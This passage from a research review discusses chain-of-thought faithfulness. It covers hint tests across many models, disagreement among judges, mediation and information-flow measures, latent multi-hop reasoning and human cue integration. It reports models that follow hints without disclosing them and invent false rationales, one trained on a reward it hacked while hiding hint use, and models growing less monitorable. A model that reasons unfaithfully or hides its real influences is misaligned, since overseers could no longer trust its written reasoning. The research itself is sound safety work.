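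The researchers then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also disclose more in it. The rate at which it mentioned the hints rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, and it learned to do so on more than 99 percent of prompts. In most of the test settings, it mentioned using the hint in its chain of thought less than 2 percent of the time, and it often argued at length that the wrong answer was right. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a milder version with arithmetic problems, where three quarters of the hints in training were correct. During training, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often but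 still rarely mentioned them. In both experiments the reward depended on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 reasoning models with public weights, from nine developers. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

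Model size explained little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, but their rates were 56.3 and 81.0 percent. Young suggests that training matters more. This is plausible, but the study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of training.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 74.8 percent of cases, nearly twice the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues had found. Young offers several reasons for the difference. The hosted version of the model may have changed, and the judges applied different standards. Young's hints were also more direct. For the hint that appeared to reveal how an automatic grader worked, Chen and colleagues inserted a snippet of Python code, whereas Young stated in plain English which answer the grader expected. A model may well be more likely to comment on a plain statement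 than on code.

Whether the hint is right may also matter. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the conflict tends to appear in the text, whereas a correct hint fits whatever argument the model constructs for the answer. If this pattern is general, tests that use only wrong hints overstate how often models acknowledge hints.

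Small models can do much worse than most of the 12. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles and games with several different rewards. The trained models acknowledged influential hints in at most 34.0 percent of cases with the researchers' own reward, and in at most 20.2 percent with any other.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

All these rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgments in 74.4 percent. When a panel of three language models also voted on the cases the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 percent. The third method, which used Claude Sonnet 4, found acknowledgments in 69.7 percent.

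The phrase search counts any mention of the hint. Sonnet's instructions were stricter, requiring it to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The difference matters most when a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also chose B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet tends to reject it because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

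Young considers both readings defensible. But in an influenced case, the model had chosen a different answer without the professor's hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. This is better described as a misdescription than an omission, because the model mentions the hint but misstates its role. A single faithfulness rate combines these cases with those in which the model never mentions the hint.

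For the professor hints, the search and panel together found acknowledgments in 97.3 percent of cases and Sonnet in 53.9 percent. In 883 cases only the search and panel accepted the account, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two judges would reach if they assigned their labels at random at the same overall rates:

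$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

For hints about the automatic grader, kappa was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two overall rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points.

The rankings of models and hints also depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the search and panel but seventh by Sonnet. Young concludes from Sonnet's verdicts that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, meaning a professor's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer. But by the search and panel, models acknowledge the professor hint more often than any other.

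Adding up Young's counts gives a more robust estimate. Both methods found that the model acknowledged the hint in 6,439 cases (63 percent) and did not in 1,069 (10 percent). They disagree about the remaining 27 percent. Even where they agree, both could be wrong, because no human labelled the cases and the panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought. That is roughly 1,000 tokens, and OLMo-3-7B-Think typically wrote almost four times as many, so the panel could not have seen an admission near the end.

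### What the model thinks and what it answers

Users often read only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which Young based on the same experiment, found that words related to the hint are much rarer there than in the thinking text. In 5,820 of its 10,506 cases, only the thinking text contained such words, and in another 1,236 neither text did.

This gap varies greatly between models. The table shows the two judgments of the chain of thought for eight of the models, and the results of the keyword search in each text. All figures are percentages except the number of cases.

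| Model | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by search and panel | Hint words in thinking text | Hint words in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 997 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
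| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is the extreme case, with hint words in 93.0 percent of its thinking texts and none of its answers. The reason may be that its answers were very short, rather than systematic concealment. For example, one question asked what share of Americans consider free media very important, and included a hint that unauthorized access to the answer key had revealed the answer to be B. The model repeated the hint in its thinking text, concluded that it should answer B, and then gave only the letter B as its answer.

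For the models with the largest gaps, most of the answers without hint words were just a letter. That was a reasonable response, since the prompt had told the models to select exactly one option. A bare letter explains nothing, so it seems odd to call it an unfaithful explanation. GPT-OSS-120B's 0.0 percent shows that a user who saw only the answer would learn nothing about the hint, but not what the model would have written if asked to explain its choice.

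The answers that do give reasons are more informative. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its thinking text that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. The hint pointed to D, and the model chose it. Its answer gave a false account of that choice, arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. Nothing like this argument appears in the thinking text. Step-3.5-Flash also chose D and gave a true account of why, writing that D was correct according to the provided answer key. But it left out what a reader would most want to know, that the prompt described the key as stolen.

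The keyword counts are also rough because some keywords are common in ordinary reasoning, such as "consistent" for the hint about the model's supposed earlier answer and "source" for the metadata hint. A thinking text of several thousand tokens is much more likely to contain these words by accident than a one-letter answer, so the search probably exaggerates the gap. Output limits cut some answers short, which may widen the gap by up to about 3 more percentage points. Neither problem is likely to account for a gap of more than 50 points.

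### Hints that take some work

In these experiments the model could read the answer directly from the hint. Dhoot compared such simple hints with hints that a model has to decode, as Emmons and colleagues had done in an earlier study. A typical hint of the second kind numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to C.

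Dhoot tested 11 models in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on questions they could usually answer correctly without a hint. For each model, Dhoot measured how often it followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that same answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that needed decoding, it was at most 5 points, and models that followed these hints generally wrote out the calculation. The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too high, because OpenAI shows only a summary of its models' reasoning, and the summary may leave out a mention of the hint.

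This could mean that the models needed to write in order to decode the hint. But when Dhoot tried more kinds of puzzle, some models could solve certain puzzles without writing anything, and they still usually mentioned the hint. In every combination of model and puzzle, models failed to mention at most 30 percent of the hints they followed. Dhoot has no firm explanation and warns that models might stop mentioning hints if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

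The results fit the arithmetic case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku could add without writing out the steps. As models become able to do more in one forward pass, they could leave more intermediate quantities unwritten. OpenAI's newer models seem harder to follow through their written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Monitorability is a broader measure than the rate at which a model mentions hints, so the decrease can't be compared with the figures above.

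### Ordinary questions

Few users plant hints in their questions, so the omissions could be a product of the test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for them without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Unless X and Y are tied, exactly one answer should be yes. Sometimes a model systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

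At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, but a mistake about X or Y would normally produce one yes and one no. The researchers present preliminary evidence that the models leaned toward yes or toward no on such questions and then wrote arguments to fit. In those arguments, the models discussed X and Y but did not mention the leaning.

The rates reached 13 percent for one model in commercial use, but were only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. The low rates for these last two models, whose rates on the hint test were 39 and 25 percent, don't show that they are nearly always faithful in practice. The hint rates count only cases in which something is known to have changed the answer, while most questions here may have involved no such influence. The comparison also detects only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction,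 so it would miss a leaning toward yes that happened to support the right answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found models using subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer to a hard mathematics problem look like a proof, which hid that the model had guessed.

### A hint is not an intermediate quantity

A hint is part of the input, but a leaning toward yes arises inside the model, so the leaning is closer to the subject of the earlier sections. In the notation from the Dallas example, the hint test measures how the output $y$ responds when the input $x$ changes, whereas an intermediate quantity $m$ has to affect $y$ while $x$ stays fixed.

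The test still provides indirect evidence about $m$. A hint can change the answer only through what the network computes from it, so some intermediate quantity must carry its influence. If the chain of thought never refers to the hint, it has probably left that quantity out too. This inference can fail, because the hint might lead the model to reconsider a fact about the question that the chain of thought then states and relies on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* finds that unmentioned hints can act through the written reasoning, and researchers disagree about what the omission proves in such cases.

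The evidence is weaker still when a model does mention the hint, because the model can copy the hint's words from the prompt without any access to how they affected its answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9 percent therefore gives little reason to think it could report something like Claude's estimate of 92, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh looked inside models for the hint itself, which is a more direct way to test whether an explanation draws on what changed the answer.

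## Is an account that leaves something out false, or only incomplete?

If a hint changes a model's answer but never appears in its chain of thought, the chain is incomplete. Researchers disagree about whether it is also unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, from December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A transformer computes many things in parallel, so describing its computation in a single sequence of words requires selection and loses detail. A chain that omits the hint may therefore be true but shortened.

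The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), where CoT stands for chain of thought. Any substantial decision depends on more factors than a person could list, and we don't expect people's explanations to include them all. That is uncontroversial, but people dispute whether a report may also leave out the factor that changed the answer.

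### Tests that do not look for the hint

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with two small Llama models and Gemma 3 4B. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares that marked the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. When a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought did not acknowledge it in at least 80 percent of cases, and in close to 100 percent for metadata and black squares.

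They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. The Filler Tokens test replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning steps, or FUR, adjusts the model's weights to make it unlearn a written step. The step counts as faithful if this changes the answer the model gives without a chain of thought. A chain passes if at least one of its steps is faithful.

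More than 20 percent of chains passed Filler Tokens in many settings, and 60 percent passed for Llama 3.2 3B with black squares. At least half of that model's chains that FUR could evaluate passed FUR. Gemma did relatively well on Filler Tokens and poorly on FUR, so the two tests do not measure the same thing.

Both tests measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether the reasoning is true. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write a bad argument for B, which it then reads before answering B. Replacing the argument with dots might restore the original answer, so the chain would pass even though it omits the hint. The reverse can also happen, as nostalgebraist points out, because a model may work out the answer to an easy question in one forward pass and then write an accurate account that had no effect on the answer.

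### Asking the same question many times

If a chain leaves out the hint only because it is a shortened account, another attempt at the same question might include it. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each hinted question. Call the number that gave the hinted answer $n$, and the number of those that acknowledged the hint $c$. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ acknowledges it, averaged over questions:

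$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

If two of ten responses acknowledge the hint, the chance of drawing at least one that does is 0.2 with one draw and $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78, with five. The fraction is the chance that all $k = 5$ responses leave the hint out.

With the professor hint, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at 16 samples, while the two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, extra samples barely helped any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava had reasoned that more samples would not help if the chains of thought were genuinely unfaithful, so by their test these omissions look like unfaithfulness. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, improved on all three hints, but least on metadata and black squares.

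The researchers suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not metadata or black squares. This is plausible, but it attributes the omissions to selection rather than a shortage of space. It also fits the earlier suggestion that Claude named preeclampsia but left out its rough estimate of a sum because people usually mention a diagnosis.

The rising curve for the professor hint is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model acknowledged the hint at random in 13 percent of its responses, faithful@16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 0.89, but a user who read one response would usually see no acknowledgment. Zaman and Srivastava answer the objection that their measure picks out lucky responses by arguing that random acknowledgment should produce similar growth for all three hints. But if the random rate for one hint were 0.1 percent, its faithful@16 would be only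 0.016, and its curve would look flat.

The judge that detected acknowledgments is another weakness. By the researchers' own labels, only 36 percent of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. Faithful@k is especially sensitive to false alarms because it needs just one success in $k$ draws. The researchers repeated the Filler Tokens and FUR tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held, but this does not fix the problem for faithful@k.

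### Influence that passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that bypasses it. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it then gives to the hinted option. The direct and indirect effects are

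$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenters add the hint but keep the old chain. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out and insert the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted option starts at 10 percent, rises to 30 percent with only the hint added, and rises to 45 percent with only the chain replaced. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 35.

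For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the professor. Some chains worked largely by making the other options less likely. The hint test gives almost the same result for metadata and black squares, but the two hints seem to affect the answer differently. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, which seems to mostly bypass the written reasoning. The indirect effect was usually larger with black squares, which seem to change the answer by changing the reasoning.

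The researchers also used the logit lens to look for the professor hint inside the models. This method converts an intermediate activation into the tokens the model would favor if that activation were its final state. In chains that never mentioned the professor, words from the hint ranked among the top five tokens at some positions, such as after "however" or at the start of a numbered step. The hint may have shaped how the models built their arguments, but this method alone cannot show that those traces affected the answer.

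A chain of thought can transmit a hint's influence to the answer and still be false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* retells a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and derived 4 from it. Attribution analysis indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it would lead to 4. If the model then used the written 0.8 to reach its answer, mediation analysis would find an indirect effect of the hint on the answer through the chain. But the chain falsely presents 0.8 as the result of calculating a cosine.

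### When the missing factor decided the answer

Zaman and Srivastava's title is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The original version of that paper, from July 2025, holds that a faithful chain must disclose all the relevant causes of the answer, though it need not match the internal computation one to one. It distinguishes a faithful chain from a causal one, whose steps affect the answer but may leave out other causes. A causal chain is still better than one with no effect, because the steps it shows contributed to the answer.

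The revised version, from November 2026, requires only the "critical" causes. It accepts Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argues that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. It reports that 21.7 percent of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, as classified by a language model, built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain reflects the model's computation. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so.

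The revised version also separates omissions by how much harm they do. It calls a chain that rationalizes a hinted answer "actively misleading", and a chain that leaves out an internal shortcut "lossy, not false". One example of the second kind is Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. That label seems too lenient, because Claude also described a carry that the circuit analysis did not find.

The two sides therefore agree that a chain may leave things out, and they disagree mainly about factors that decided the answer. In a hint test, the hint decided the answer in the influenced cases, except those due to chance. Brevity is a weak reason for omitting the hint, because mentioning a professor's opinion takes only a few words, and in Anthropic's study the chains that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it.

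Under the practical standard Zaman and Srivastava propose, an account has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. A chain that argues for B meets this standard on the hinted question. But if asked what the model would answer without the hint, the same observer would probably still say B, and would be wrong.

Leaving out Texas causes no such error. A reader told only that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas can still predict that the model will answer "Sacramento" if the prompt mentions Oakland instead. So a reasonable test is whether an omission would mislead a reader about what would change the answer. A chain of thought that leaves out a decisive hint fails this test, even if every sentence in it is true.

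*Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations of model behavior with counterfactual experiments and does not need planted hints. It reports cases where the chain of thought states no false cause but still isn't enough to predict the model's action. The researchers note that most people would not call these chains unfaithful. They are incomplete in a way that matters, and a test that looks only for false statements would miss them.

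### Sufficient, complete and necessary

*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, from May 2026, gives completeness a mathematical definition. It treats a response as a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$, and asks whether the information that determines the answer travels from $P$ through $C$ to $A$ or takes a shortcut from $P$ to $A$. A faithful chain must meet three conditions:

| Condition | Definition | Meaning |
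|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | $H(A \mid C)$ is low | The chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer |
| Complete | $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$ | Given the chain, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer |
| Necessary | $A$ depends causally on $C$ | Changing the chain changes the answer |

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the prompt would reduce it:

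$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

Suppose half the prompts contain a hint, and the model writes the same chain for all of them but answers B with the hint and D without it. Given the chain, the two answers are equally likely, so $H(A \mid C)$ is 1 bit. The prompt determines the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C)$ is also 1 bit, and the chain is incomplete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses an unmentioned hint of this kind as its standard example of incompleteness.

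Suppose instead that the hint also changes the chain, so that the model argues for B with the hint and for C without it, then follows its own argument. Both quantities are now zero, and swapping the arguments would change the answers. The chains meet all three conditions, although neither mentions the hint. The definitions therefore test whether the influence passes through the text, but not whether the text gives the true reason for the argument it contains. A black-square hint that acted entirely through the chain would not count as a failure.

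The conditions are also hard to measure. For sufficiency, the researchers give the chain to another model and measure how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two conditions, they either block attention from the answer to the prompt or the chain and measure how the answer probabilities change, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token. They tested these measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 percent. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but the blocking measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time.

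### Working that a model has to write down

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, proposes treating the chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad. If a model needs the scratchpad for a calculation, the calculation should leave traces there, even if the model never explains what it is doing. There is no such reason to expect a trace of an influence that the model can take in within one forward pass.

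METR adapted Anthropic's hint test to make correct guesses less likely. The researchers first gave 198 multiple-choice science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints. It answered 52 wrongly the first time and got 16 of these right the second time. METR therefore switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers and used only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model answered one of these correctly when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

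METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, and others required the model to work it out. In one, a note attached to a code change gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To measure difficulty, METR asked each model to solve the hints without writing anything first. A hint counted as trivial if the model was right at least 99 percent of the time, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was right at most 1 percent of the time.

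METR judged the chains by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge the hint, while relaxed faithfulness also accepts a chain that shows every major step in working the hint out. If a hint says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later add 7 to the 16, and answer 23. This chain meets only the relaxed standard, because it shows the steps without acknowledging the hint.

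Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with difficult hints, but they almost never failed the relaxed one when they needed the chain of thought. Among 21,272 such responses, METR found three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint. In the dream example, the model writes down the intermediate quantities 16 and 23 because it needs them. It doesn't need to write where they came from, and it can misdescribe their source and still meet the relaxed standard. The result is a reason to trust that a chain of thought will contain a hard calculation, but not to trust its explanation of why the model did that calculation.

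METR also asked OpenAI's o3 model to decide, without seeing the prompt, whether a response had used a hint. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the responses that had used one and 96.2 percent of those that had not. It did about as well at recognizing responses that used trivial hints, which were often not mentioned in the chains of thought. This is probably because the problems were too hard for the models to solve, so a correct answer without a proper solution stood out.

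The gap would be harder to see on ordinary questions. The responses without hints also came from easier problems, so o3 may have noticed that difference instead. The setup was also artificial because METR had to write a special prompt to make the models use the hints, many of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ignored more than 85 percent of the time. METR expects simple influences, such as an applicant's ethnicity in a résumé review or a wish to agree with the user, to leave little trace.

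### How many steps can stay unwritten?

METR's argument depends on how much a model can do before it has to write. Greenblatt measured this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) with questions that combine several facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. That question takes two lookups, or hops, because the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. It has to answer at once, without writing out the steps.

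GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro reached 34 percent and Opus 4 reached 7 percent. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that showed reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model also used reasoning in other responses and the service did not return it.

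The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include a boost from filler. When the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. The strongest models can now benefit from meaningless tokens without the special training that nostalgebraist described as necessary in 2024. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation it allows and not from what the words say.

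Recalling facts seems to be part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the need for recall in *The Depth Ceiling*. They gave models a list of links that formed several branches of equal length from a central point, named the end of one branch, and asked for the first point on it. With no other clues, a model has to trace the branch, so the branch's length sets the number of steps.

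A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few examples in the prompt and its reasoning turned off. The standard was lenient, since a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches in the graph. Models trained to write out the steps solved 20-step problems, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

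The ceiling seems to come mostly from how models learn. Models trained directly on six-step problems never got beyond guessing, but some that had trained on five steps could later handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to do at least 15 steps almost perfectly because their training mixed short problems with long ones. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that the number of layers also limits how many steps a model can take without writing them down.

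Models learn to answer two-hop questions slowly from ordinary training text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, correctly answered about half of a set of two-hop questions about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. All the models could recall individual birth years almost perfectly.

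A quantity computed many steps into a long calculation is therefore more likely to appear in the text than Texas or the estimate of 92, though METR warns that it isn't guaranteed to be readable. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step computation a model could do without putting it into words, so that AI companies can disclose how much their designs allow.

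## Why can people report what they see but not the cues they used to see it?

People also reach answers through quantities they don't report. Someone watching a friend walk away can say that the friend looks as tall as before, but not how the visual system computed that. Psychologists have studied such cases for more than a century. They can test whether an unreported quantity is just hard to describe or whether the person can't use it at all, although they can't edit a person's internal state the way researchers edit a model's activations.

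The example of the friend comes down to simple geometry. An object's visual angle is the angle it takes up at the eye. For an object of size $S$ at distance $D$, the visual angle $\theta$ satisfies

$$S = 2D\tan(\theta/2)$$

A person 1.8 m tall fills about 20.4 degrees of the visual field at 5 m but only 10.3 degrees at 10 m. The image in the eye shrinks by about half, yet the person looks about equally tall. Psychologists call this size constancy. Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, mentions other constancies, such as a cup that looks the same color all over although part of it is in shadow, and a voice that sounds equally loud from across the room. Constancy is never total, so people can still see some difference between the near figure and the far one.

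The visual system needs information about distance as well as visual angle to judge the friend's height, because a small object nearby can fill the same angle as a large one far away. In *Within- and Cross-Modal Distance Information Disambiguate Visual Size-Change Perception*, Battaglia, Di Luca and colleagues (2010) showed ten people a ball that grew or shrank while it moved toward or away from them, and asked only whether it was inflating or deflating. Without information about distance, people relied on how the size of the image changed, so a shrinking ball that approached fast enough seemed to inflate. Seeing the ball with both eyes corrected most of these errors. Feeling its movement through a robot arm attached to a finger helped seven of the ten.

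The experimenters asked about size, but the answer depended on distance, so distance is a good candidate for an intermediate quantity. The evidence is indirect, as it was in the hint tests, because the experimenters changed the input and not anything inside the brain.

### Conclusions without premises

The German physiologist and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception in the 1860s as unconscious inference. On this view, the visual system infers the most likely cause of the light reaching the eye, as a person might reason from premises to a conclusion, but the viewer becomes aware only of the conclusion. For the friend walking away, the premises are an angle and a distance, and the conclusion is a height. Knowing that the conclusion is wrong does little to change it, which is why two equal lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after one has measured them.

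The inference behind constancy need not be sophisticated, since animals that could never explain their reasoning have constancy too. Cohen cites evidence of size constancy in newborn babies, goldfish and amphibians, and of color constancy in honeybees. Knowledge does help people somewhat, since their color constancy is better for familiar fruits and vegetables. Cohen concludes that several mechanisms produce constancy, some of them more like thought than others.

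The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people have trouble reporting visual cues because of how the mind is organized. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he proposed that modules carry out perception. These are specialized systems that run fast and automatically and take little account of what a person believes. A visual module computes a series of representations between the light at the eye and a description of the scene. Central thought, which handles belief, decision and deliberate speech, has free access only to the last of these representations. Fodor called this limited central access, though he allowed that people can reach some intermediate representations by using more attention or memory.

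Fodor's claim does not specify what happens to the earlier representations. They might persist inside the module, where central thought cannot access them, or the module might irreversibly merge them into its output. Research on how people combine cues has focused on the second possibility.

### Two cues, one slant

Suppose a person is judging the slant of a tiled surface, meaning how far it tilts away from facing the viewer. One cue is texture, because the tiles look smaller and more crowded toward the far edge. Another is binocular disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. Neither cue is exact. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, set out the standard account of how to combine them. Let $s_t$ and $s_d$ be the slants that texture and disparity indicate, and let $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_d$ be the typical sizes of their random errors.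 The reliability of a cue is $r = 1/\sigma^2$, and the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{s} = w_t s_t + w_d s_d, \qquad w_t = \frac{r_t}{r_t + r_d}, \qquad w_d = \frac{r_d}{r_t + r_d}$$

The more reliable cue gets more weight, and the reliability of the combined estimate is the sum of the two cues' reliabilities. This rule is optimal if neither cue is biased and their errors are independent and normally distributed. Many experiments with small conflicts between cues have found that people come close to following it.

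Suppose the two cues are equally reliable, and texture indicates a slant of 30 degrees while disparity indicates 40. The combined estimate is 35 degrees. It would also be 35 degrees for a surface where both cues indicate 35, or where one indicates 25 and the other 45. An observer with only the combined estimate could not tell these surfaces apart. Psychologists call such stimuli metamers. The best-known metamers are colors. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow.

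Averaging the cues discards the disagreement between them. This usually doesn't make slant judgments worse, because if both cues come from the same surface, the disagreement is only noise. A system that exists to estimate slant has no need to pass it on. So people may be unable to report the cues simply because the average they are left with doesn't contain them.

The weights would be hard to report too, because they keep changing. If the error of disparity is half that of texture, disparity gets a weight of 0.8. A surface that slants by 30 degrees according to texture and 40 according to disparity then appears to slant by 38 degrees, rather than the 35 that equal weights would give. Disparity becomes less reliable with distance, so the same pair of cues can give a different percept farther away. Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) tested the model by measuring the reliability of each cue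 at a range of slants and distances. According to Landy and colleagues, the best weights can differ between parts of one large surface. Someone who reports relying mostly on texture could therefore be right about the far edge but wrong about the near one.

Some researchers reject the weighted average altogether. Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2023), in *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues*, object that depth judgments are often biased, and that surfaces seem deeper when more cues are present, which averaging unbiased estimates doesn't predict. In their model, the cues combine like the sides of a right triangle:

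$$\hat{z} = \sqrt{(k_t z_t)^2 + (k_d z_d)^2}$$

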